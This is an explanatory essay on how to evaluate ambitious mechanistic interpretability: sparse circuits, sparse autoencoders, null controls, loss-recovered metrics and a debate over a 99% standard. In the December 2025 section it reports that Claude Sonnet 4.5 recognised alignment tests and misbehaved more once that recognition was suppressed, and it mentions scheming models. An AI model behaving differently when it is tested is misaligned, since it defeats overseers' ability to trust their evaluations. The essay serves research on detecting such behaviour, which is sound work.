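# How to Judge Whether Ambitious Interpretability Is Making Progress

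## What ambitious interpretability sets out to do, and what would count as traction

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies why a model produces the outputs it does. Engineers build a language model by running a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Nobody writes the instructions the model follows, so even its makers can't simply read how it works, and they need interpretability to find out.

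*Ambitious interpretability* aims for a full or nearly full mechanistic understanding of a neural network, meaning a step-by-step account of its internal computation that a person can follow. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the aim as completely reverse-engineering a model's computations. It concedes that this work has so far been less immediately useful than the shallower method of reading a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. But an account this detailed should need fewer assumptions and so deserve more confidence. Researchers disagree about whether the work is making progress, partly because they apply different tests.

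### A circuit small enough to read

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, and each layer in turn reads from this list and adds to it. Each slot in the list is called a channel. The layers are of two kinds, MLP and attention. An MLP layer consists of units called neurons and processes each token separately. An attention layer carries information from earlier tokens to later ones through several "heads" that work in parallel. The model's activations are the numbers it computes on a particular text, so they change with every input, while its weights stay fixed after training.

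In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models of this kind on Python code under the unusual constraint that most of the weights had to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then looked at how a model closes a string. Python accepts 'hello' and "hello" but no mixture of the two, so the model has to close the string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

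The entire algorithm has two steps. First, the first MLP layer detects the quotation mark and its type, using one neuron that is active on both kinds of mark (a quote detector) and another that is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one (a quote-type classifier). Then, in layer 10, an attention head uses the detector to attend from the last token back to the opening mark, and the classifier to copy that mark's type to the last token, so the model predicts the matching mark.

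Drawn as a graph, it has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Each node is a neuron or a single channel, and each edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. A *circuit* is a set of components and connections that researchers say carries out one behaviour. This example shows successful reverse-engineering, which starts from raw numbers and ends with a procedure that a programmer could rewrite in a few lines.

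A pruning algorithm isolated the circuit by *ablation*, which means removing a component's contribution, often by replacing its activation with an average, to see what changes. The algorithm ablated as many nodes as it could while keeping the error on the task near a fixed target, and the remaining nodes made up the circuit. People then spent about a day on each of three circuits, working out what the nodes did. They had chosen those three because they looked simple, which is a reason for some caution about the results. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), a replication from the Anthropic Fellows Program, gives another reason. It reproduced the main results but argued that the circuits do not match the model's true computations. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* to the degree that it matches those computations.

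### Features, probes and steering

Ordinary models are much harder to interpret. Each neuron connects to thousands of others and tends to respond to many unrelated things. One hypothesis, superposition, is that the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, with different concepts sharing some of the same neurons. If that is right, the single neuron is the wrong unit to study. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are patterns in the activations that they take to represent one concept each.

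Their main instrument has been the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It approximates an activation vector $x$ as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant offset, each $d_i$ is a direction in the dictionary, and $f_i$ measures how strongly that feature is present. On any given input nearly all the $f_i$ are zero. Training rewards a small error $x - \hat{x}$ and also a short sum, and the two pull against each other. In practice some error always remains, and whatever the model does with that remainder goes unexplained. It is not even settled that neurons were such a bad unit. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as SAE features do.

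Two other tools need far less theory. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a concept. *Steering* means adding or subtracting a direction in the activations to change what the model does.

### The split of December 2025

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from complete reverse-engineering over the past year. It now practises *pragmatic interpretability*, which means choosing a problem that bears on whether advanced AI goes well, finding a measurable task on today's models that can stand in for it (a *proxy task*), and trying the simplest methods first. Its main example came from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehaviour on the company's alignment tests because it had become good at recognising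 tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction for that recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The DeepMind team said that ambitious work, including its own, had disappointed it, but it called such work one bet among several and did not ask anybody to stop. Nanda had already given up hope of full reverse-engineering by July 2025, when the podcast host Robert Wiblin interviewed him.

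Leo Gao, the first author of the sparse-circuits paper, used *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* the same month to defend the older goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. He said he was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI's team. He argues that the field has been finding steadily simpler and more faithful circuits and has plenty of room to continue. He expects this understanding to help where behaviour alone cannot separate two hypotheses, such as whether or not a model is scheming, and to provide knowledge that still holds for systems unlike today's. He grants that full understanding may be impossible.

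Gao admits that there is no watertight definition of full understanding, and the first commenter under his post pressed the point. If it means that some person can answer any question about the model, no person can hold that much detail. If it means that the person can work out any particular answer given enough time, they must still show that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it, which again requires all the detail. And if a good but fallible argument is enough, the commenter could not see why the work should still count as ambitious rather than pragmatic. Gao's post partly answers this by pointing out that research on AI capabilities has advanced very fast without an agreed definition of artificial general intelligence. That is fair, but it means that judging progress depends entirely on the measures of partial progress.

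### Explanations, methods and programmes

A critic who says interpretability "doesn't work" may mean a particular explanation, the method that produced it, or the whole research programme. Evidence about one is only weak evidence about the others.

An explanation is a claim about how one model does one thing, and it should be judged by whether it is true and on which inputs. The quote circuit explains one task, but when Gao and colleagues checked its nodes on all the training data, only some kept a single clear meaning. A follow-up, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, applies this broader test to individual weights.

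A method can have a bias that no single explanation would reveal. Cross-layer transcoders, relatives of the SAE, learn to imitate a model's MLP layers. Researchers substitute them for those layers to get a *replacement model*, which they use to draw *attribution graphs*. These diagrams show which features influenced other features and the output on a single prompt. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a test on a toy model that computes Boolean functions and whose circuit was already known. Where the toy model worked in several successive steps, the transcoders could substitute a sum of one-step shortcuts, producing an explanation that matched the model's behaviour but got the mechanism wrong.

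The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on SAEs before cutting back. It still considers them useful for finding things that nobody thought to look for, but judged that they did not justify the field's level of investment. This was also a judgement on a method, and not quite one on ambitious interpretability in general, since the quote circuit was found in a model that researchers could read without an SAE.

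A research programme is a set of methods and a bet that they will improve, and finding one clean circuit is little evidence that they will. Gao and colleagues report that they cannot yet scale sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. They also think such models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities, and have begun trying to link a sparse model to an existing dense one so that the sparse model can be used to explain the dense one. Programmes also compete for researchers, and the DeepMind team's central claim is that the next person to join the field will probably do more good working on proxy tasks.

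### Level and rate

A programme can be far from its goal and still be getting closer to it, and Gao thinks this is true of ambitious interpretability. He says in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics anyone can think of, so researchers have to use weaker ones.

Gao's evidence on the rate of improvement starts in 2022, when researchers worked out how a small model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." (the answer is Mary). Their circuit contained over two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels, and left out the MLP layers entirely. By late 2025, Gao could cite behaviours of roughly similar complexity that half a dozen channels and neurons explain, under a slightly stricter ablation test. By this crude count, the number of components fell more than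 two hundredfold in three years, while the score on the hardest metrics stayed at zero.

The comparison overstates the field's progress, however, because the 2022 researchers studied an existing model, while Gao's team trained new ones to be easy to read. Gao acknowledges this in a footnote and guesses that the techniques will extend to existing models. The sparse-circuits paper has a cleaner figure. At equal performance on the training objective, circuits in the sparse models are about 16 times smaller than those in dense ones. That is still a large gain, but it comes from changing the model and doesn't show any improvement in reading the models that people actually use.

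A good rate of progress can also mislead if improving the metric doesn't bring the field closer to its goal. SAE designers kept improving *loss recovered*, the share of the loss gap between an ablated model and the intact one that an explanation closes. The DeepMind team, which contributed to this work, says in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it could not use these gains to learn what SAEs were good for. The field might also improve every year on fixed tasks and still fall further behind, because a full explanation would have to cover everything current models do, which now includes writing long chains of thought, calling tools and acting over many turns.

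Gao and the DeepMind team both think that anything close to complete reverse-engineering is far off. They disagree about how fast the field is progressing and how to measure that progress.

### Illusory insights and unimportant ones

In a 2024 talk, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks described two fears about any finding in the field. The first is that the finding is illusory. Saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier, can look just as convincing when the classifier has random weights and has learned nothing. The second is that the finding is true but unimportant. Marks's invented example is a rounding quirk that makes one model's internal vector for the phrase "tough luck" 1.00001 times too long, which nobody could do anything with.

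The fear that findings will be unimportant applies especially to ambitious goals, because true findings can accumulate for years and still leave a field far from its goal. Marks observed that neuroscience has presumably learned some real things relevant to making a truth serum, yet as far as he knows, no serum based on neuroscience works better than alcohol. It is hard for researchers inside a field to tell whether a few more findings would be enough.

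Nanda draws the same distinction in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He says an objective task helps researchers find true insights, but true insights are not necessarily useful, so the task must also represent something that matters. The academic position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* argues for judging explanations partly by what they enable people to do, without requiring every study to be useful immediately. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises the opposite concern, that a method can improve a metric without teaching anyone anything about the model, and that a field that watches only the metric will stop noticing when this happens. The Sonnet 4.5 result illustrates this gap, since by the DeepMind team's own account, the researchers achieved it with a highly incomplete understanding of what was going on in the model.

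Most of the tests that researchers have proposed bear on one of Marks's fears more than the other.

| Test | Fear it addresses |
|---|---|
| Run the same analysis on a network with random weights | Illusory |
| Measure how much of the model's performance the explanation accounts for | Illusory, mainly by exposing what the explanation leaves out |
| Check that a circuit is necessary, sufficient and small | Illusory |
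| Intervene on the model and see whether behaviour changes as predicted | Illusory; also unimportant, if the behaviour matters |
| Predict what the model does on inputs nobody has tried | Illusory |
| Prove or estimate the model's accuracy from the explanation | Illusory, in the strictest form |
| Find hidden behaviours in a blind audit | Both |
| Beat prompting, probes and other simple methods | Both; this is Marks's own remedy |
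| Fix targets and forecasts in advance | Neither directly; it stops people from choosing the yardstick after seeing the result |

Most of the tests on the list are meant to catch illusory explanations. The quote circuit could pass the first six and still not help anyone decide whether a frontier model is safe to release.

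## Controls that rule out findings an untrained network would also give

A *null control* is the same analysis run where there is nothing to find, most often on a copy of the network with random weights. Interpretability results usually come with a score, such as a probe's accuracy or how closely a circuit reproduces the model's output. The score means little by itself, because the method might score well on a network that has learned nothing. A probe that detects a concept with 75% accuracy is good evidence that training taught the network something about the concept if probes on random networks reach 50%, but almost no evidence if they reach 74%.

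The other tests, including those of practical usefulness, all produce scores, so they all need this control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false discoveries in the field, points out that a utility benchmark without a null can also return spurious findings.

### Saliency maps

Some of the saliency maps that Marks used as his example of an illusory finding failed this control. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran two versions of it on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In one, they replaced the network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and redrew the map at each stage. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A map that explains what the network learned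 should change in both cases.

Plain gradient maps, which show how much a small change to each pixel would affect the output, changed when layers of the network were random. Guided Backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave nearly the same map no matter how many layers were random. Its maps looked like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

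Two other methods were harder to judge because they multiply a gradient by the image itself, which kept the outline of a bird visible even after several blocks of the network had been randomized. But the signs of the map's values were scrambled, and the rank correlation between those values and the original map's fell to zero almost immediately. An analyst judging by eye could have mistaken these maps for real explanations.

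*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued in response that the outcome depends on the images. It used purpose-built tasks in which each picture contained several objects but only one determined the label. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave visibly different maps for a random network. So a method can fail a null control because the test data make it impossible to pass.

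### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made three kinds of random copy: one with every weight random, one that kept only the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the model's input and output), and the model before training. They also fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each token, so that no feature could have a consistent meaning.

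To score a feature, one language model reads passages that activate it and writes a description. A language model then uses the description to judge whether highlighted tokens activate the feature. On the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, and only the noise version scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider on the smallest models. Loss recovered could not be used to compare them, because a random network predicts text badly with or without an SAE.

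Heap and colleagues did find one difference. Features in the trained model's later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while features in the random copies responded to only one token or a few at every depth. A feature that fires only on the word "bank" scores well because it is easy to describe, but an untrained network can have such features too.

This points to the main reply on behalf of SAEs, which is that a random network can contain real structure. Suppose the input to a layer is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse list of the things present in the text and the columns of $D$ are their directions. A random layer that multiplies by a matrix $W$ produces

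$$Wx = (WD)z$$

This is the same sparse list with new directions, so an SAE may recover $z$ from the random layer's output too. Its features would then represent accurate information about the text that the network had merely passed along. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, but in toy experiments Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks preserve this kind of sparsity and perhaps increase it. They didn't settle which of these two effects explains their main result.

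A matched score therefore weakens the score as evidence of a learned computation, but it doesn't show that the feature is false. Heap and colleagues make the same distinction, and say they are not claiming that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

### Measuring the increment over a random network

The salmon comes from neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead one in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that appeared to respond. The standard analysis at the time made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has the same trouble and proposes a formal test. Researchers run their method on the trained network to get a score $T_{\text{obs}}$, then on $B$ randomised networks to get scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$, and compute

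$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

A small $\hat{p}$ means that random networks rarely do as well. With twenty random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, which is just below the customary 0.05. Some nulls, such as randomly rotating the activations at one layer, take no more compute than a single run of the model, so the size of today's models doesn't justify skipping them.

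The paper applies the test to probes. Probes at every layer of BERT, an older language model, predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of 100 random versions of BERT. Averaging a sentence's activations in a random network probably still preserves much of the information about which words the sentence contained, and those words are often enough to predict sentiment. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random versions.

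In the third case, which involved place names, linear probes on Pythia-160m's embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Probes still explained about 38% after the embeddings had passed through random layers. The trained layers did better than the random ones, clearly so by the end of the network, and that difference is the quantity of interest. But the embeddings were also trained, so this control measures only what the later layers add. A control with random embeddings would measure something different, so researchers need to say which one they used.

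### Random dictionaries on trained models

A control can also randomise part of the sparse autoencoder instead of the model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues did this on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). In two versions, they set either the decoder (which holds the dictionary's directions) or the encoder (which determines when each feature is active) to random values and froze it. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

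The baselines' main scores were close to those of fully trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 on how well descriptions fit the features, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts (for example, making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French).

These figures make the random dictionaries look better than they are, because the soft-frozen version isn't very random. A cosine of 0.8 lets training turn a direction by about 37 degrees, which is a lot in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The strictly frozen versions did worse, reconstructing about 60% of the variance, compared with 85% for the trained SAE and 79% for the soft-frozen one, and scoring roughly 0.6 on editing. The exception is concept detection, where a fully frozen decoder tied with the trained SAE at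 0.70 in one setting. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by luck, so concept detection provides very little evidence that the features are learned. The other metrics provide some, though less than their users had assumed.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check directly whether SAEs recovered them. In the more realistic of two settings, four SAE designs each reconstructed 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%, mostly the common ones. They present these results as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, rather than a verdict on SAEs themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) adds a best-case control, an oracle that contains the true features of synthetic data. A benchmark should rank this oracle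 well above SAEs with random weights.

Trained dictionaries can clearly outperform random ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE features to match corresponding entries in, for example, two biomedical vocabularies, and compares them with features from a random dictionary of the same width. The rule, fixed in advance, was that the paper would keep its title only if the trained features did significantly better in at least 12 of 16 comparisons. On the biomedical tasks, they scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher in mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the right match always comes first. However, about 11% of the random dictionary's features never fired in a calibration sample, and activity was spread much less evenly across its features than across the trained ones, so a better-tuned random dictionary might close part of the gap.

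### Several explanations can pass at once

When a finding beats a well-chosen null, its score depends on something the network learned in training, but the finding may still be wrong. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) took SAE features that had passed an initial screen in two small Pythia models and tested their consequences on fresh text. These features held up at a rate of 0.46, compared with 0.07 for control features that fired equally often, so the screen had selected for something real even though more than half of the features it selected failed.

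A deeper difficulty is *non-identifiability*, where several incompatible explanations meet the same standard equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and many circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly. There were also several valid interpretations of what the neurons in a given circuit computed. The researchers then proposed two different algorithms and looked for each in the network. Both aligned perfectly with the network's internal states under intervention, each in more than one place.

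*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a simple network that takes one input $X$, either 0 or 1. Two internal nodes copy the input, so $A = X$ and $B = X$, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The output therefore always equals $X$. To test a candidate circuit, a researcher sets every node outside it to 0 and checks whether the output still equals $X$.

| Candidate circuit | Right on ordinary inputs? | Right when $X=0$ and $A$ is forced to 1? | Right when $X=0$ and $B$ is forced to 1? |
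|---|---|---|---|
| Neither node | No | No | No |
| $A$ only | Yes | Yes | No |
| $B$ only | Yes | No | Yes |
| $A$ and $B$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Three circuits match the network perfectly on ordinary inputs. Preferring the smallest makes matters worse here, because it discards the complete circuit and leaves a tie between two partial ones. Only the circuit with both nodes still matches the network when each node is forced in turn. For example, when $X = 0$ and $A$ is forced to 1, the network outputs 1, but a circuit containing only $B$ predicts 0. It is obvious which interventions to try in this toy example, but finding them is an open problem in a large network, where a backup path may operate only in some contexts.

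How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues allow that someone who only wants to predict or control a model could accept any explanation that serves that purpose. This is a problem for ambitious interpretability, which aims to find the mechanism the network really uses. The choice of explanation can also matter for control. An engineer who believed the "$A$ only" circuit and removed $A$ to stop the behaviour would see no change, because $B$ would still produce it. Where the evidence can't separate the candidates, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them.

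### Stability across seeds and rewordings

If several explanations fit equally well, arbitrary choices may determine which one a researcher ends up with. An easy check is to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the random seed (the number that determines a network's starting weights), and see whether the explanation changes too.

SAEs do badly on this check. Paulo and Belrose (2025) report the problem in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists instability across seeds among the known failure modes. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that SAEs can function similarly without reproducing the same features. Since the model studied stays the same, the differences must come from the SAEs. They might be harmless if each SAE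 had found a different subset of the true features, but then no single dictionary would list them all.

Results from retraining the model itself are harder to interpret, because two models with the same behaviour may have learned different mechanisms. Rewording the prompt raises a similar problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites evidence that small input changes can radically alter an explanation, and that circuits vary with minor experimental choices. If a circuit changes when "gave a drink to" becomes "handed a drink to", the method may be unstable, or the model may process the two sentences differently. Repeating the analysis of each wording with other seeds and settings helps to separate these possibilities.

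A method that gives stable results still needs a null control. Guided Backpropagation gave some of the most stable saliency maps that Adebayo and colleagues tested, but the maps were stable because they barely depended on the network's weights.

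## How much of a model's performance an explanation accounts for

An explanation can beat every null control and still leave out most of what a model does. To find out how much it leaves out, researchers replace part of the model with what the explanation predicts for that part, and see how much worse the model gets at predicting text. They measure this with the model's *loss*, which is the average of $-\log p$ over many tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better.

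*Loss recovered* places the explanation on a scale between the ablated model and the intact one:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{explanation}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

An explanation scores 0% if it does no better than ablation, and 100% if the model predicts text as well as before.

Suppose, to take an invented example, that a strong model has a loss of 2.0 and that ablation raises it to 7.0. A much weaker model has a loss of 3.3. If someone offered the weaker model as an "explanation" of the strong one, it would score

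$$\frac{7.0 - 3.3}{7.0 - 2.0} = 74\%$$

although nobody would have learned anything about how the strong model works. Most of the distance from 7.0 to 2.0 is easy to cover, because even a weak model knows common words and basic grammar. The last part is expensive, since loss falls slowly as developers spend more computing power ("compute") on training. If loss scales as compute to the power −0.05, a model with loss $L$ needs only $(2.0/L)^{20}$ times the compute of the strong model.

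| Loss with the explanation substituted | Loss recovered | Training compute that would give the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 74% | about 0.004% |
| 2.5 | 90% | about 1% |
| 2.1 | 98% | about 38% |
| 2.05 | 99% | about 61% |

So an explanation that recovers 90% of the loss leaves the model performing like one trained with about a hundredth of the compute. Real scaling curves will give different numbers, but near 100%, a percentage point of recovered loss can still correspond to a large difference in compute.

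### The choice of ablation and of text

The score also depends on what the researchers compare the explanation with. The explanation with a loss of 2.5 scores 90% when the ablated loss is 7.0. Zero ablation, which sets activations to zero, can put the model into a state that never occurred in training. If that raised the loss to 12.0, the same explanation would score 95%. Mean ablation, which substitutes an average activation, usually does less damage. If it raised the loss only to 4.0, the explanation would score 75%. Instead of ablating, some researchers set the bottom of the scale with a crude predictor such as a unigram model, which uses only how common each token is.

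In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao also treats the choice of texts to average over as part of how strict a mean ablation is. An average over sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" still contains whatever those sentences share, including the fact that a name comes next, so a circuit only has to account for which name it is. Averaging over all the training text removes that fact too, so the circuit must also account for a name coming next. Gao's team used this harder version for its sparse circuits. He notes that it is still weaker than causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference.

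A score on a narrow set of texts may also be a poor guide to how the same component behaves on other texts, as with the best-known component in the field.

### Induction heads and copy suppression

An *induction head* is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If a text has mentioned "Kofi Annan" and the latest token is "Kofi", the head raises the probability of "Annan". Researchers have found heads that do this on repeated strings of random tokens in models with up to 13 billion parameters.

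In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Neel Nanda and colleagues debated how much of a model an explanation has to cover, and disagreed about whether such heads count as understood. Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, both of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, were sceptical of the field, though Greenblatt thought putting some resources into it was a reasonable bet. Nanda defended the field.

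Shlegeris denied that induction heads exist, in the sense of heads that the induction hypothesis explains well. Nanda asked him how much of the loss researchers would recover, relative to mean ablation, if they replaced the heads with Python code that does strict induction. Shlegeris guessed 10–20%, and Greenblatt thought that was about right, given Redwood's causal scrubbing results.

Nanda had never claimed that the heads do nothing else. He listed several variants of induction, such as matching a longer stretch of earlier text or choosing between two earlier continuations. He argued that language models could have been incomprehensible inside, and that induction heads are evidence against this. Greenblatt agreed that models have more structure than a random network would. So the two sides accepted roughly the same facts, and a score of 10–20% is consistent with the pattern being real and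 with most of the head's work being unexplained.

Nanda thought the best example of an explanation that holds on all kinds of text was in *Copy Suppression* (2023), his paper with Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Cody Rushing. The paper explains what one head does in GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that token's probability. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it would make a second "love" less likely.

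Nanda said the researchers recovered 77% of the head's effect on the loss when they allowed it to do only copy suppression. The figure fell to 30–40% when they also restricted the head's query, the vector that determines which earlier tokens it attends to, to the directions they thought mattered. The first result supports a claim about what the head does, while the second experiment also tested a claim about how the head finds the right token, which the researchers understood less well. Nanda added that his colleagues had sampled cases where the head helped most and, as far as he knew, had found only variants of copy suppression, such as cases where the model had split a word into different tokens.

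Shlegeris would not call 30–40% a complete explanation, and he suspected that the right standard was closer to "many nines of reliability".

### The argument for 99%

Shlegeris and Greenblatt's case for such a high standard has four steps:

1. To fulfil its ambitious hopes, interpretability has to explain the abilities that make future models powerful and that weaker models lack.
2. On a scale that starts from mean ablation, a weak model is already most of the way to a strong one. Shlegeris's example was GPT-2 Small and GPT-4.
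3. An explanation can therefore score very highly without covering any of the abilities that make the strong model strong.
4. By Greenblatt's estimate, an explanation of GPT-4 that scores below 98% on web text leaves it performing no better than GPT-3.5, its predecessor. He therefore put the threshold at about 99%.

The first three steps are Shlegeris's, and they don't depend on exact figures. The weaker model in the invented example, which scores 74%, illustrates the same point. The fourth step is much less secure, since Greenblatt called it "napkin math" and said he should check his numbers. He also measured from a different starting point, a unigram or bigram model (a bigram model predicts each token from the one before it), so his 98% isn't directly comparable with a score measured from ablation.

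Nanda asked whether it would help to measure the share of the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4 that an explanation covers. Shlegeris answered that this only rescales the metric. In the invented example, making the weaker model's 3.3 the new zero turns a score of 90% into

$$\frac{3.3 - 2.5}{3.3 - 2.0} = 62\%$$

and 98% into 92%. The new scale is easier to read, because a weaker model now gets no credit, but researchers still have to decide what score is high enough.

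An explanation of GPT-4 that scored 90% could still contain a good deal that GPT-3.5 lacks, if it failed on easy tokens and succeeded on hard ones. Greenblatt granted this, but replied that nobody could tell from the score whether that had happened. An explanation would therefore need to score roughly 99% for the score alone to show that it covers something specific to the stronger model. Researchers with other evidence might accept a lower score.

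Greenblatt didn't think 99% would be enough either. He thought that even if researchers rewrote a whole model as a huge program in which each part made sense, the parts might still interact in unforeseen ways that amounted to scheming. He doubted that evidence from interpretability would ever shift his odds against scheming by more than a factor of ten. He thought it could be much easier to show that a model *was* deceptive, for instance by finding inputs that cause it to misbehave.

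### Replies to the argument

Nanda found the comparison with GPT-3.5 compelling but doubted the conclusion. He suggested that the important differences between the two models come from a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, rather than from GPT-4 being 1% better everywhere. He cited a study that found this pattern in much smaller models, the larger of which had almost no loss on more tokens.

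If Nanda is right, an average over all text is a poor measure for either side. Suppose two models differ on only 2% of tokens, and an explanation is perfect on the other 98%. It could score about 98% without explaining why the better model is better. An explanation that covered only the 2% where the models differ would be far more informative, but would score about 2%. The obvious remedy is to measure performance on tasks that only the stronger model can do.

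The two sceptics liked this idea. Shlegeris proposed adding an explanation derived from a large model to a small one, then checking whether the small model got 80% of the way to the large one's performance on a task where the large one is vastly better. Greenblatt gave the example of interview-level programming problems, of which he said GPT-4 solved 50% and GPT-3.5 solved 20%. He would be impressed by an explanation that preserved enough of GPT-4 to solve 40%. Both expected such attempts to fail, and Nanda himself was not very optimistic.

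Conmy similarly argued in the comments that performance on all text doesn't matter if researchers judge explanations on narrow tasks. Greenblatt agreed but warned that preserving 80% of a model's performance on a task is much harder than recovering 80% of its loss on web text. One likely reason is that errors compound. If a program needs 100 correct tokens in a row and the altered model gets each one right 99% of the time, it will write the whole program correctly only about 37% of the time.

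Nanda's other reply was that the ablation may cause some of the performance loss. Replacing one part of a model with an average can disrupt the step that rescales activations between layers. It can also remove a head whose output normally cancels another's, so the loss rises even if the explanation is right about what the replaced part does. Shlegeris didn't see why anyone should blame the ablation when the explanation might be wrong about something important. Nanda agreed that it would be very bad if the unexplained half of a component's effect came from a different algorithm.

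The score can depend on whether other parts of the model compensate for the part removed. *Copy Suppression* reports that when researchers remove the copy suppression head, a similar head in the next layer often takes over part of its work. Suppose that removing the first head would raise the loss by 0.10 without this backup, but raises it by only 0.05 with it. An explanation that raises the loss by 0.02 would then score 60% instead of 80%. The backup might also correct some of the explanation's mistakes, which would raise the score.

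Greenblatt was open in principle to retraining the rest of the model around the explanation so it could adapt. This would remove some of the artificial damage, but the retrained parts could also learn to do whatever the explanation had missed. The researcher John Wentworth suggested a lighter check in the comments. The copy suppression researchers could have filled the supposedly irrelevant directions of the query with random noise of the usual size instead of discarding them. If the score had recovered, part of the problem would have been the missing variation itself, rather than the information in it.

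Researchers also disagreed about whether 99% is attainable. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind said that researchers who wanted a circuit to recover 99% had to include so much of the model that the explanation was no longer simple. He guessed that this was because models really are messy, and he wasn't convinced that interpretability needs 99% to be useful. Wentworth thought 99% was a sensible working standard and that the methods were just primitive. Nanda said he would be notably less optimistic about the field if it needed 99%, because he expected models to be piles of "boring heuristics" that interact in complicated ways. But he accepted a higher bar, 99.9%, for the plan of listing all of a model's features to rule out a deceptive one.

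### Loss as equivalent training compute

An explanation can score highly even when substituting it into the model makes performance much worse. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16 million features on activations from a late layer of GPT-4. When they replaced the real activations with the SAE's reconstructions, they recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation, but the model's loss rose to what they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

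They argued that the second figure is more natural. They had ablated the *residual stream*, the list of numbers that all the layers share. Setting it to zero destroys nearly everything the model has computed up to that point, so the ablated loss is very high and even a poor reconstruction scores well.

Equivalent compute partly addresses the DeepMind team's complaint that it could not tell from such scores what SAEs were good for. The team thought perfect reconstruction was unrealistic, and did not know what to conclude from an error that had fallen but was not zero. People can at least interpret "as good as a model with a tenth of the compute", but it doesn't show which abilities the model lost or whether those abilities matter for safety.

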